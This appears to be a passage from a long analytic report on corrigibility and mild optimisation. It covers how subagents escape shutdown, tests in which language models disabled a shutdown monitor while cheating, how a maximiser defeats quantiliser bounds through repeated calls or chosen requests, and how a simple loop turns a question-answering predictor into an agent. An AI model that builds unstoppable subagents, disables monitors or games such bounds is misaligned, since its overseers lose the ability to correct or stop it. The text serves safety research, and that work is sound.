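When it has the chance, Holtman's simulated agent builds a device that would wreck electric car production if it detected an agent with only the new reward function. The real agent keeps its combined reward function, so the device never goes off. But it does go off in the hypothetical future that the agent uses to calculate its compensation, so the compensation rises. The agent then lobbies for an *earlier* button press to receive the compensation sooner. Holtman fixes this by changing the calculation so that no device in the hypothetical future could distinguish the agent there from the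 real one. The example shows that an agent can lose its corrigibility through something it builds, even when its own shutdown behaviour appears intact.

### The engine plant

Holtman also points out a case that the penalty doesn't cover. Suppose the second line makes only petrol engines. The new rewards count only complete cars, so an unstoppable engine plant would incur no penalty, and none of the four agents would have a reason from its rewards to make the plant stoppable. After people pressed the button and petrol car production ended, the plant could keep making engines that nobody wants.

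Holtman suggests several remedies. One is for society to make sure that components with stop functions are always the cheapest. This would work fairly well for the agent with full compensation, because it is indifferent when costs are equal and a small discount would be enough to sway it. It would do less to restrain an agent that writes its own software. Designers could also penalise any unstoppable subagent directly, but they would have to define "subagent" and "stopped" without loopholes. Holtman asks what should happen to a hobby club, subsidised by the agent, whose members enjoy building engines for its cars. The agent can end the subsidy, but it is much less clear that it should disband the club.

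For a remedy, Holtman relies most on the argument that advanced agents will want control over their subagents anyway. An agent in an uncertain world doesn't know exactly which subgoals it will have next year, so a subagent that it can stop and redirect is worth more to it. Holtman assumes that this incentive is enough to satisfy the fourth condition for subagents that work on subgoals, so the paper's claim to meet all five conditions depends partly on that assumption.

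The assumption is plausible for ordinary changes of plan, since few factory managers would buy a robot that they couldn't switch off. But an agent that is fully compensated for a button press plans roughly as if nobody will press the button, so the prospect of a press gives it no reason to want to be able to stop its subagents. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent will want to close the engine plant for its own reasons, such as a shortage of steel, and that being able to do so would then save it 50. The stop function is worth 0.5 to the agent. If adding the function costs 1, the agent leaves it out, even if people are 90 per cent likely to press the button.

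### Who holds the switch

People may be unable to stop a subagent even when the main agent can. In the car factory, the people's button changes the main agent's rewards, and only the main agent can signal to the second line. Pressing the button stops the second line as long as the main agent is running, notices the press and passes on the command. If people destroyed the main agent's hardware in an emergency, nothing would signal the second line to stop.

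The main agent might also prefer to be the only one able to switch off the subagent. It is compensated only when its own button is pressed, so if people could turn off the engine plant on site, it would lose production without compensation. It would therefore have a reason to lock the door or remove the plant's switch. That would be a form of bypass, and it follows from the same incentive to control the subagent that was supposed to make the subagent safe.

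*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to its legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. A subagent that does whatever the outer agent tells it is submissive. The car factory needs a subagent that takes its work from the outer agent but stops when people tell it to, even if the outer agent tells it to carry on. The paper treats the general problem of building agents that obey legitimate authority but resist misuse as unsolved.

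Some practical proposals depend on the outer agent in the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends "recursive shutdown" for systems with an orchestrator, an outer agent that splits up a job and assigns the parts to subagents. When people stop the orchestrator, it signals its subagents to stop too. The paper adds time limits, so that subagents shut down if they lose their orchestrator, and platform-wide caps on how many can run at once. The time limits seem the more robust protection, because they work even if the orchestrator never sends a signal.

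Holtman describes a similar arrangement for the main agent's button. A control centre keeps sending signed messages that permit the agent to keep using its normal rewards, and if the messages stop, the agent acts as if the button had been pressed. If every subagent had a receiver for these messages, people could stop the whole factory by no longer sending them. But somebody would have to make sure that the main agent installed the receivers.

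### Counting subagents in the definition of shutdown

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) includes subagents in its definition of shutdown. In its model, the AI makes a first decision, a human then either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the AI makes a second decision about how to respond. A separate variable, S, records whether the AI "and any subagents" have shut down. The model can therefore represent an agent that is willing to obey at the second decision but can't, because at the first decision it built a subagent that won't shut down.

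They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three requirements:

- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the AI and all its subagents shut down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse for the human than stopping.
- **Caution:** the expected result of shutting down is never worse than a neutral level, so the agent can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

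Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent has a non-negative expected value for the human. The definition concerns behaviour, so it can apply to an agent that isn't a utility maximiser. The definition is also demanding, and the chatbot in their running example would fail it by opening a new window to continue a conversation the user had ended.

They then ask which designs would meet the definition. Utility indifference does so, in a weakened form, only under strong assumptions, one of which is that the agent will still be able to obey later, whatever it does first. That assumes away the problem of the building site. An alternative, causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses the policy with the highest value of

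E[U_N | do(no request)] + E[U_S | do(request)].

The word "do" means that we imagine somebody setting the request by hand, regardless of how the agent has influenced it. The agent can't gain by changing the chance of a request, but it has to prepare for both cases. On the building site, software with a stop function scores 99 + 0 = 99, and software without one scores 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the agent now adds the stop function. It gives up one unit of normal utility before anyone makes a request, so it doesn't meet the fifth condition in its strictest form, but this seems acceptable.

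Causal indifference gives the agent a reason to care about unstoppable subagents, but someone still has to decide what counts as an unstoppable subagent. If U_S counted only complete cars, a causally indifferent agent would also build the unstoppable engine plant. Carey and Everitt's variable S covers all subagents by definition, but they say that how to define shutdown has received little attention, and that switching off a system may achieve nothing if it has outsourced its work to other agents. Causal indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed, and people who don't know about the engine plant are unlikely to ask the agent to close it.

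### Ranking safety above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward whose discounted sum an agent maximises can satisfy all five conditions across the whole class of environments with three features. First, the agent can switch itself off, after which it earns zero for ever. Second, it can tamper with its reward, replacing all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one. Third, there are catastrophic states that people would hate but that the reward function scores as positive.

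The impossibility result doesn't contradict Holtman. Nayebi's agent maximises the rewards it will actually receive, so it has a reason to tamper with them. Holtman's agent judges every future by its present reward function, so it gains nothing by switching to one that returns a large constant. Holtman also excludes worlds that can force the agent to lose its reward function. The impossibility result therefore applies to rewards that are both mistaken and open to tampering, and it doesn't rule out some designs with a single utility function.

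Nayebi's alternative has five separate objectives, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and, last, doing the task. They are weighted so that no success at the task can make up for a safety failure. For subagents, Nayebi adds a "spawn" action that creates a new agent, and requires every agent created this way to inherit the same five objectives. This would cover the engine plant if the factory agent used the spawn action to build it, but not if the agent bought the plant or persuaded a human to build it.

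Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many rounds, but only under very restrictive conditions. Let γ be the weight of a reward one round later compared with an immediate one, and B the sum of the largest possible contributions from the five objectives. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to be greater than 2Bγ / (1 − γ). One of these margins is smaller than the weight of the fourth objective, and B is more than four times that weight because the first three objectives have larger weights, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward two rounds away at less than 1.3 per cent of an immediate one, whereas Holtman's factory agent has a γ of 0.9. The guarantee as stated therefore doesn't cover agents that plan far ahead, although Nayebi's result for a single round doesn't need this condition.

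Inheritance matters because checking a finished subagent is hard. Nayebi shows that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one could build an agent that idles while the program runs and misbehaves if it finishes. A perfect safety checker could then determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved no checker can do. However, Nayebi says that a fast randomised test can certify that the probability of failure within a limited number of steps is exactly zero. This looks too strong, because an agent might misbehave only if it draws one particular number out of 2^100, and sampling its behaviour would almost never reveal this.

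### Delegation in newer work

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) is the closest recent attempt to meet the fourth condition. It lets the agent refuse corrections without penalty, then rewards it as if it had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. Suppose an agent can walk straight to a target, where it risks a shutdown request on the way, or first take a detour to a button that blocks such requests. The direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses any request and 6 if it accepts them, and the detour is worth 9. If we forbade refusal, the agent would take the detour. Under Hudson's scheme, the direct route scores 10 and the detour 9, whether or not the agent accepts requests, and accepting adds, say, 0.1, so the agent takes the direct route and accepts.

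Hudson extends this to subagents, successors and any agents they create in turn. The agent can also refuse corrections on their behalf, so it loses nothing by making them correctable, and the penalty for creating an incorrigible one is larger than any possible gain. Under these assumptions, Hudson proves that each agent in the chain will be corrigible. But the proof assumes a list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson says that fully defining such actions is beyond the paper's scope, and suggests that in the short term the list could consist of training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Assembling an engine plant from ready-made software would not be on that list. Unlike Holtman's design, Hudson's ensures that an agent loses nothing by making its subagents correctable, but both designs need somebody to define in advance what a subagent is.

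Hudson also tested the basic scheme, without subagents, on three language models by changing only their instructions. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it noticed. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases. With the transformed goal, the figure fell to 1 per cent. They still tried to cheat about 92 per cent of the time, so the transformed goal made them easier to stop but no better behaved.

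Other recent work leaves out subagents. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad explicitly sets aside the requirement that people keep control as a system evolves, and concentrates on whether an agent will shut down on request. He argues that a request is itself evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and that an agent that cares about human preferences would respond to it. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something it has found in the street but drops it when he asks. But willingness to obey doesn't solve the problem of the building site, because an agent that sincerely wants to obey when asked may already have built machines that have no stop function.

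Current tests have the same limitation. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into the record of a task and observes whether an agent stops, postpones, refuses or asks to verify the request. This measures one agent's answer but, even if the answer is "stop", not what happens to anything the agent has started. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues more generally that limited tests of individual agents don't guarantee that people can correct the whole system. Its own model covers only permission checks and has no shutdown action, but the paper says a suitable test would need agents that people can shut down and that create successors, so that testers can see whether the shutdown reaches those successors.

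## A module that does not optimise hard, called many times by an agent that does

Designers can limit how long an agent works, with an off switch, and how hard it searches for the best result. One design that limits search, the quantiliser, has a mathematical bound on its expected harm. But the bound covers only a single decision, and a maximiser that uses a quantiliser as a module can call it ten thousand times.

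### Good enough

Programmers often limit how far ahead a chess program searches so that people can enjoy playing against it, which is a crude example of mild optimisation. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues point out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that many other AI systems are mild only because they lack the ability to do more, so we cannot rely on them to stay mild as they improve.

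Mild optimisation is different from having a low impact. Arbital illustrates the difference with an agent that has to paint one car pink with as few side effects as possible. The agent might still search as hard as it can for a way to reduce the side effects to zero, and that search could itself produce strange results.

The obvious way to build a mild optimiser is satisficing, which means accepting any option that meets a set threshold. The broomstick with a threshold of 0.95 was a satisficer, and its rule still allowed a flood. Satisficing would work well if the agent always found easy plans before extreme ones, but Taylor and colleagues say it may not.

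Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference, also argued that a satisficer may approve of becoming a maximiser. Suppose the satisficer's threshold is an expected utility of 0.95. It could work out a detailed plan worth 0.96, or rewrite itself as a maximiser of the same utility function, which would be worth 0.99. Both options meet the threshold. The rewrite may even be easier to find, because the satisficer only needs to know that the maximiser would do well, not what it would do. Building a separate maximiser and leaving the job to it meets the threshold for the same reason.

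On Arbital, Yudkowsky therefore asks for more than a modest rule of choice. He says a mild optimiser should be reflectively stable, meaning that it would not approve of making itself less mild, and should not approve of building subagents that optimise harder than it does. He lists this as an open problem. Solving it would not address the harder optimisation already present when a maximiser has built the mild optimiser, because the requirement is about what the mild optimiser itself builds.

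### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a more precise kind of mild optimiser, the quantiliser. It needs a trusted distribution, γ, which gives the probability of each action under some source that people consider safe, such as a human doing the same job. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected utility, takes the top fraction q of γ, and picks an action at random from that fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises the proposal, describes the quantiliser as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

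Suppose a school needs money for a new roof, and γ describes what its parents' committee would do:

| Plan | Money raised | Probability under γ | Probability with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance fraud | £1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Auction | £2,000 | 0.0499 | 0.499 |
| Sponsored run | £500 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Cake sale | £200 | 0.7 | 0 |

The top tenth of γ contains the fraud, the auction and part of the sponsored run. Dividing their shares by 0.1 gives the last column. If utility is just the money raised, a maximiser would choose the fraud every time, and the quantiliser once in a thousand times. The committee itself would choose it once in ten thousand times.

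The guarantee follows from that division. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser picks action a. It is γ(a)/q for actions clearly in the top fraction, less than that for an action on the boundary, and 0 for the rest, so it is never more than γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be a hidden cost of each action, which can be anything as long as it is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = E_γ[c]/q.

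The expected harm from using a 0.1-quantiliser is therefore at most 10 times that from using the trusted source, and for a 0.01-quantiliser it is at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the harm is. It could be fraud, pollution or something no one has thought of.

No rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility than a quantiliser. If a rule gave some action a probability above γ(a)/q, the whole cost might lie in that one action, and the rule would break the bound. The best rule therefore gives the action with the highest expected utility as much probability as the bound allows, then does the same for the next one, until it has used up all the probability, as a quantiliser does.

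The protection comes from γ, and randomness alone provides little. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a theoretical study of which decision rules tend to favour power, covers quantilisation from a uniform distribution. A uniform distribution doesn't favour ordinary actions over bizarre ones, so there is no reason to trust it. If γ instead describes how careful people act, it also helps with the satisficer's problem. Careful people rarely hand a job to an unlimited maximiser, so a quantiliser rarely does either, even if the maximiser would score well.

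### When the guarantee is worth something

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what the guarantee requires. He splits the designer's true goal into an explicit part, which the agent uses to rank actions, and an implicit part, which the designer left out. Quantilisation has the best guaranteed performance if the implicit part can only lower an action's value, or can raise it only up to a known limit. If the implicit part can raise or lower the value without limit, only pure imitation of the trusted source has any guarantee.

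This is because hidden benefits can mask hidden harms. Suppose half of a company's usual decisions have an unnoticed benefit of 100 and the other half an unnoticed harm of 100. On average, these cancel out. But the top hundredth by profit might consist entirely of harmful decisions, and then a 0.01-quantiliser does 100 units of harm every time. This is consistent with the theorem, because if we count only the harms, the trusted source has an average harm of 50, and the theorem's limit is 5,000, which is too high to be useful. Taylor recognised this weakness for cases where ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

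Carey also tried quantilisation on three video games in which the agent's score was a poor guide to the real aim. In a walking game, for example, the agent earned points for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. Carey trained the quantilisers to imitate only the best-scoring human demonstrations. They did better on the real aim than the maximisers in all three games. However, they clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only in the walking game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game where the guarantee applied. The paper's abstract overstates these results when it says that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

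Quantilisers remain mostly theoretical. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls them more a tool for exploring ideas than a practical design, and in a discussion of risk-averse AI in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant says that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends a simple approximation, which is to take N samples from the trusted source and keep the best. An action a can be chosen only if it is sampled, which happens with probability at most Nγ(a), where γ(a) is its probability under the trusted source. Keeping the best of 100 samples therefore has the same cost bound as a 0.01-quantiliser, although about 37 per cent of the time the chosen action falls outside the top hundredth.

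The same commenter compares quantilisation to a common way of training chatbots, which penalises a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the changes in probability on a logarithmic scale. An average protects less well than quantilisation's cap on how much more likely each action can become. Suppose training raises the probability of one harmful answer from one in a million to one in a hundred and scales the others down. That answer becomes 10,000 times as likely, whereas a 0.01-quantiliser could make it at most 100 times as likely. Yet the divergence is only about 0.08, compared with 4.6 for the quantiliser.

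### Ten thousand calls

Now put a 0.01-quantiliser under a maximiser. The calculation that follows is this report's own. Suppose the trusted source gives a certain harmful output once in a million times. By the guarantee, the risk from one call to the quantiliser is at most

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Most people would probably accept that for a single decision about a school roof.

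The outer agent sends the same request 10,000 times, and each draw is independent. It throws away every result except the harmful one, which serves its goal best. If the module is at its limit, the probability of getting the harmful output at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

The module's guarantee has held on every call. If the outer agent had used the trusted source 10,000 times instead, its chance would have been about 1 per cent.

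The outer agent has in effect undone the quantiliser by sampling repeatedly and keeping the best result, which is also a way to approximate a quantiliser. Keeping the best of N results from a q-quantiliser can produce an action a with a probability of up to Nγ(a)/q. With these numbers, N/q is 10,000 × 100, or one million, so the combined system has only the guarantee of a quantiliser with q = 0.000001 and is close to a maximiser over everything the trusted source might ever do.

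The 63 per cent figure is for the worst case, in which the harmful output always ranks in the module's top hundredth. If it never ranks that high, the module never returns it, however often the outer agent asks. The designers can't count on it ranking lower, because quantilisation is meant to protect against harms that the ranking doesn't reflect.

The figure of one in a million is also hard to establish. The largest of Carey's three collections contains 3,835 demonstrations. If none of them showed a certain harmful act, its true probability could still be around 0.08 per cent, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence range. The bound on the risk would then be about 8 per cent for a single call and more than half for ten calls. To establish a much lower probability, designers need reasons to trust the source beyond its record of past behaviour.

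### Harm that takes two outputs

The outer agent may need two outputs that are dangerous only together, as in the three-capability example. Suppose each half has a probability of one in a million under γ. Two draws from the trusted source then give the first half followed by the second with a probability of 1 in 10^12. Each draw from the quantiliser can multiply its half's probability by 1/q, or 100 here, so the pair's probability can rise by a factor of 1/q², or 10,000, to 1 in 100 million. At those rates, an outer agent that makes 10,000 calls has about a 40 per cent chance of getting both halves, compared with about 1 in 10,000 with the trusted source.

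Taylor knew about this problem, and according to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. In one of her examples, a player names two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum. Under γ, every number is equally likely. A quantiliser with q = 1/8 that chooses each number separately always names two numbers above 0.875. If it instead chooses the *pair* from the top eighth of all pairs, it needs only a sum of at least 1.5. Suppose something terrible happens exactly when both numbers are above 0.875. The risk is 1 in 64 under γ, 1 in 8 when the quantiliser chooses the pair as a whole, and certain when it chooses the numbers separately.

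If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each decision, repeated quantilisation does at most 1/q times as much harm as using the trusted source equally often. Taylor described a trading program for which assuming this would be disastrous. Every minute, the program buys or sells one share, and under γ either is equally likely. Unknown to its designers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1. After a million trades, it runs the record as software, and one particular sequence of trades would produce a dangerous AI.

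No single trade in that sequence is suspicious. Each has probability one half under γ, so a program that makes it with certainty only doubles its probability. Taylor didn't think separate quantilisation would produce the sequence by itself. But suppose a maximiser calls a 0.5-quantiliser for each trade and tells it which of the two options to rank first. The top half of γ is then exactly the trade the maximiser wants, so the maximiser can build the dangerous program from trades that are each harmless alone.

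Later theoretical work extends quantilisation to agents that move through a series of states. It assumes that each state has its own hidden penalty and that the penalties add up over time, and it gives an efficient way to compute the best policy under that assumption. For the trading program, the state would have to include the contents of the other computer's record, because a model that tracked only share prices would leave out the danger. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, also studies quantilising agents that act over many steps. According to Carey, it analyses only ergodic problems, which roughly means that the agent can always get back to where it was, so it does not cover irreversible mistakes. The agent's designers must also set its threshold in advance, and the paper leaves open when an agent could adjust the threshold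 for itself.

### Choosing the request

γ depends on the request, although so far the harmful output has had the same low probability on every call. A locksmith may explain how to open a certain safe once in a million conversations, because almost nobody asks. Among conversations with people who say they are locked out of that safe, the figure might be one in a thousand. A 0.01-quantiliser that imitates the locksmith could then give the explanation as often as one call in ten. At that rate, ten calls would give the outer agent a 65 per cent chance of getting it. If the locksmith would answer at least one such customer in a hundred, the bound on each call reaches 100 per cent and no longer limits the risk.

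This is input selection, and it does more damage than repetition. The outer agent can get a dangerous answer without making the locksmith behave badly, by finding a request to which that answer is an ordinary reply. People also rely on context that the module may lack. A real locksmith might become suspicious of a customer who rang ten thousand times, but a module that treats each call as a new conversation can't detect the pattern.

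### Limits that would restore a guarantee

Capping the module at N answers limits the risk from a single harmful output to N × γ(harm)/q. With the original numbers, the module can answer only ten times if this risk is to stay below 1 in 1,000. Setting q = 1 would allow 1,000 calls, but the module would then only imitate the trusted source. The cap also has to cover every copy of the module, or the outer agent can make a hundred calls by using ten copies. A less restrictive measure is to store the first answer to each request and reuse it if the request is repeated. The outer agent can still get a new answer by changing a word in the request.

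People could write a fixed list of permitted requests, with the ranking to use for each, and check that γ is safe for every one. This prevents the locksmith problem and stops the maximiser from dictating the trades. But it also makes the module much less useful, since nobody can list in advance every question a capable agent will need to ask. The agent can also repeat a request on the list, so the number of requests still needs a cap.

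The module could limit how far it moves from the trusted source, γ, over a whole sequence of calls by keeping a running product. After each output, it would divide the probability it gave that output by the probability under γ, and multiply the running product by the result. It would choose its output probabilities so that no output could take the product above 100. Any complete exchange with the outer agent would then be at most 100 times as likely as it would have been with the trusted source answering, whatever the outer agent does between calls. For harm that takes two specific outputs, this lowers the maximum factor from 10,000 to 100.

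The sequence bound leaves the module little room to optimise, however. One call at q = 0.01 can use up the entire allowance, after which the module can only imitate. If it spreads the allowance evenly over 100 calls, it can discard only the worst 4.5 per cent of γ each time, which hardly improves on imitation. The bound also doesn't protect against harm from repeated calls. Over 10,000 calls, the trusted source itself would have about a 1 per cent chance of giving the harmful output at least once, and 100 times that is about 100 per cent, so the bound rules nothing out. The outer agent therefore still needs a cap on its calls, and if it chooses the requests, people still have to make sure that the trusted source would be safe in answering them.

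### Aiming at a target instead of the top

Aspiration-based designs give the agent a target, such as an expected total of four apples, which it tries to hit rather than exceed. The agent does not rank actions from best to worst. Suppose it can walk to a market and buy either three apples or six. It first works out the lowest and highest expected totals that each action allows, which for walking to the market are three and six. Since four lies between them, it goes to the market and buys three apples with probability 2/3 or six with probability 1/3, which gives an expected total of four.

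In a longer task, the agent repeats this at every step. It picks one action that would fall short of the current target and one that would exceed it, mixes them in the right proportion, and passes a new target on to the next step. If its predictions are correct and the original target is achievable, the expected total equals that target.

Hitting a target exactly on average is not enough to make an agent safe. An agent that had to restore the Earth's average temperature could get the right expected value by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Designers of such agents therefore want them to choose among the policies that hit the target by other criteria, such as avoiding extreme actions. The agent has this choice because many policies usually hit a target in the middle of the range, while only a few reach the maximum.

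Those criteria are hard to write. In one example, an agent wants fourteen apples within a week and can pick at most six a day. A rule against extreme targets made it pick six on each of the first two days. A rule against extreme amounts made it do nothing for four days, pick two on the fifth, and then pick six on each of the last two days to catch up. Both rules looked only one step ahead, and the designers are working on versions that look further.

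An aspiration-based agent used as a module has a different weakness from a quantiliser, because the outer agent can set its target to the highest achievable value. In the market example, walking there and buying six apples is the only policy with an expected total of six, so a single request for six turns the module into a maximiser. Its designers could make it reject targets near the top of the achievable range, but the outer agent could still ask for four apples a thousand times. The designers also acknowledge that such an agent might cause others to maximise something on its behalf, which their work doesn't yet cover.

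### A maximiser inside a bounded agent

In the opposite arrangement, a bounded agent directs a maximiser. A chess program that searches as hard as it can for the best move is safe enough when its user only wants to play chess. A maximiser whose plans affect the wider world is harder to use safely.

*Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven AIs*, a LessWrong post, discusses whether an AI ultimately motivated by virtues would still tend to seek power. The post accepts that some version of instrumental convergence holds for pure consequentialists, agents that do whatever they think will bring about a certain outcome. But it suggests that an AI could plan towards outcomes in an inner loop while an outer loop tries to live up to virtues such as loyalty. There seems to be no general reason why taking over the world would be the best way to be a loyal friend.

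One commenter objected that this hides most of the difficulty. If we knew how to build a consequentialist part that reliably serves the outer loop, we could probably use the same technique to build a task-based AGI that reliably serves *us*. The commenter agreed that an inner planner has no reason to seize power if it optimises mildly and the outer loop gives it easy, bounded tasks. But people will also want such an AI for hard tasks, such as stopping other AIs from taking over, and gaining a lot of power may be the easiest way to do them. The author replied that serving a virtue might limit which actions the planner considers at all. The commenter thought any subgoal that serves a larger purpose would do the same, so the virtue adds nothing.

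The commenter seems to be right that virtue doesn't solve the problem of connecting the two loops. A loyal agent that asks a maximiser for a plan still has to judge the plan, and how well that works depends on what the maximiser sends. Suppose the outer agent approves every harmless plan, catches 99 per cent of harmful ones, and asks for another plan each time it rejects one. With a mild planner whose plans are harmful 1 per cent of the time, the plan it accepts is harmful about once in 10,000 times. If the task is so hard that 99 per cent of a maximiser's highest-scoring plans are harmful, the same agent accepts a harmful plan about half the time.

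Here the bounded agent calls the maximiser repeatedly, and each rejection gives the maximiser another chance to send a harmful plan that the judge can't recognise. If the judge gives up after three plans, the risk falls to about 3 per cent, but the judge is left without a plan 94 per cent of the time.

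## A question-answering system inside an agent's loop

A quantiliser still chooses actions. A more cautious design, like Bostrom's oracle, would only answer questions and leave every choice to its user. But a short program can turn such a system into an agent, without changing the system itself, by sending it questions and acting on the answers.

### The landlord's program

In this example, a predictor receives a description of a situation and a question about it, and returns a probability. It can do nothing else, and it keeps no memory of earlier questions. It is also calibrated, which means that events it gives a probability of 80 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time.

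A landlord who wants a tenant to leave by 1 June writes a program that repeats four steps:

1. Write down the current situation and a list of possible actions.
2. For each action, ask the predictor how likely the flat is to be empty on 1 June if somebody takes that action.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability, using the landlord's email, bank account and control of the boiler.
4. Add the result to the description and start again.

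In the first round, the predictor gives 30 per cent for going to court, 60 per cent for offering the tenant £2,000 and 80 per cent for turning off the heating. The program turns off the heating. The tenant buys an electric heater, and this is added to the description. In the next round, the predictor gives its highest figure, 85 per cent, for cutting off the electricity.

If an empty flat has a utility of 1 and an occupied one 0, each probability is the expected utility of an action, so the program is a maximiser. It contains no knowledge about tenants, all of which comes from the predictor. Like the calculator in the profit-maximising shop, the predictor is the same system as before, but the combination has different properties:

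| Property | Predictor | Predictor and program together |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the world | No | Yes |
| Favours one outcome | No | Yes, an empty flat |
| Keeps a memory | No | Yes, in the description |
| Stops after each answer | Yes | No |
| Calibrated | Yes | Not always, for the actions it chooses |

To explain the last row, suppose the program considers 200 actions, each with an actual 50 per cent chance of working. The predictor gives 50 per cent for 199 of them and, by mistake, 99 per cent for the other. If nearly all its other 99 per cent answers are sound, this mistake hardly affects its overall record. But the program picks the action with the highest prediction, so it picks the misjudged one every time.

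### Karnofsky's case for tools

The best-known argument for building question-answering systems comes from Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the organisation that later became MIRI. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but has no goal that it could serve by tricking the user. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it.

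According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the alternatives. He thought programmers could keep these steps separate in most software, so a general AI could run as a tool and be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

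He also answered some objections. If a tool needs more data, it can recommend collecting some and explain why. If people use a tool to improve itself, the process can end after a fixed number of rounds and produce a new tool. If somebody builds an agent anyway to get ahead in a race for power, his answer was security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

The problem is that steps that are easy to separate are also easy to join. The landlord's program is the same as Karnofsky's tool, except that it carries out what the tool would summarise. The tool is safe only while a person reads the summary and makes a real decision. Karnofsky himself suggested that people could gradually skip some reviews of proposed data collection once they had found that the process worked. Skipping any single review is sensible, but if people skipped enough of them, no person would be left in the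 loop.

Karnofsky also expected tools to be the default form of general AI, but this has not happened. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists agent announcements from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. These were ordinary business plans, and customers wanted the products.

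### Competition

The essayist Gwern Branwen had predicted this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His economic argument is that people slow a system down. If a human supervisor takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of computers, the humans at first made the teams stronger, but by about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, decided more and more games.

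Gwern also argues that agents learn better. A program that can request labels for the pictures that are hardest for it to classify needs fewer examples than one that receives pictures at random. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, began by predicting the moves of human players and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

The economic argument has held up well, but it supports removing the person rather than changing the predictor. A company that wants speed can run a tool in an automated loop without modifying the tool. The people who follow a tool's advice can even form the loop themselves. Gwern points out that when thousands of drivers follow the same navigation app, its routes change the traffic, and may make it worse, even though the app controls no cars.

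The argument about learning goes further because it implies that developers will change the module too. But many of Gwern's examples involve choices such as which part of a picture to process or which example to study next, and AlphaGo's moves took place on a simulated board. A system can make choices like these without a goal in the outside world, so developers can get some of the benefits of agency without most of the risk. This would be much less reassuring if the system chose experiments to run on people.

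### "Make me an agent"

Armstrong, who argued that satisficers may approve of becoming maximisers, makes what he calls a somewhat weaker argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose we ask a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with our resources. These include the tool itself, which may be cleverer and faster than anything else we own. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this as a side effect, or simply by having people consult the tool often and always take its advice.

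Despite the title, the argument doesn't require the tool to want anything, only a search broad enough to include such plans and a score based solely on success. Google Maps doesn't search plans in which it drives the car. But if somebody added "give the predictor control of the locks and the bank account" to the landlord's list, the predictor might give it a 95 per cent chance of success, and that could be an honest answer. The program would then carry out the plan, which a person reading the answer could refuse to do. The program would gain little from doing so, because the predictor's answers already decide everything it does.

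One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite job and stop has no reason to become open-ended. Creating an agent that makes paperclips forever, for example, would violate an instruction to make a million and stop. Armstrong replied that a tool can stop its own calculation without limiting what its hardware and software do afterwards. A tool told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest one that turns it into an agent.

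Each of them seems right about a different instruction. If "stop" refers only to the calculation, the tool has met the instruction once it has printed the plan, whatever the plan leads to. If the goal is instead to have a million paperclips by Friday and no machine still working on them on Saturday, any plan that leaves an open-ended agent behind fails, as the commenter says, but a plan that turns the tool into an agent until Friday night still succeeds.

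The protection also depends on who sets the goal. A careful person might include the clause about Saturday, but a maximiser that sends requests to the tool has no reason to.

### Predictors at the core

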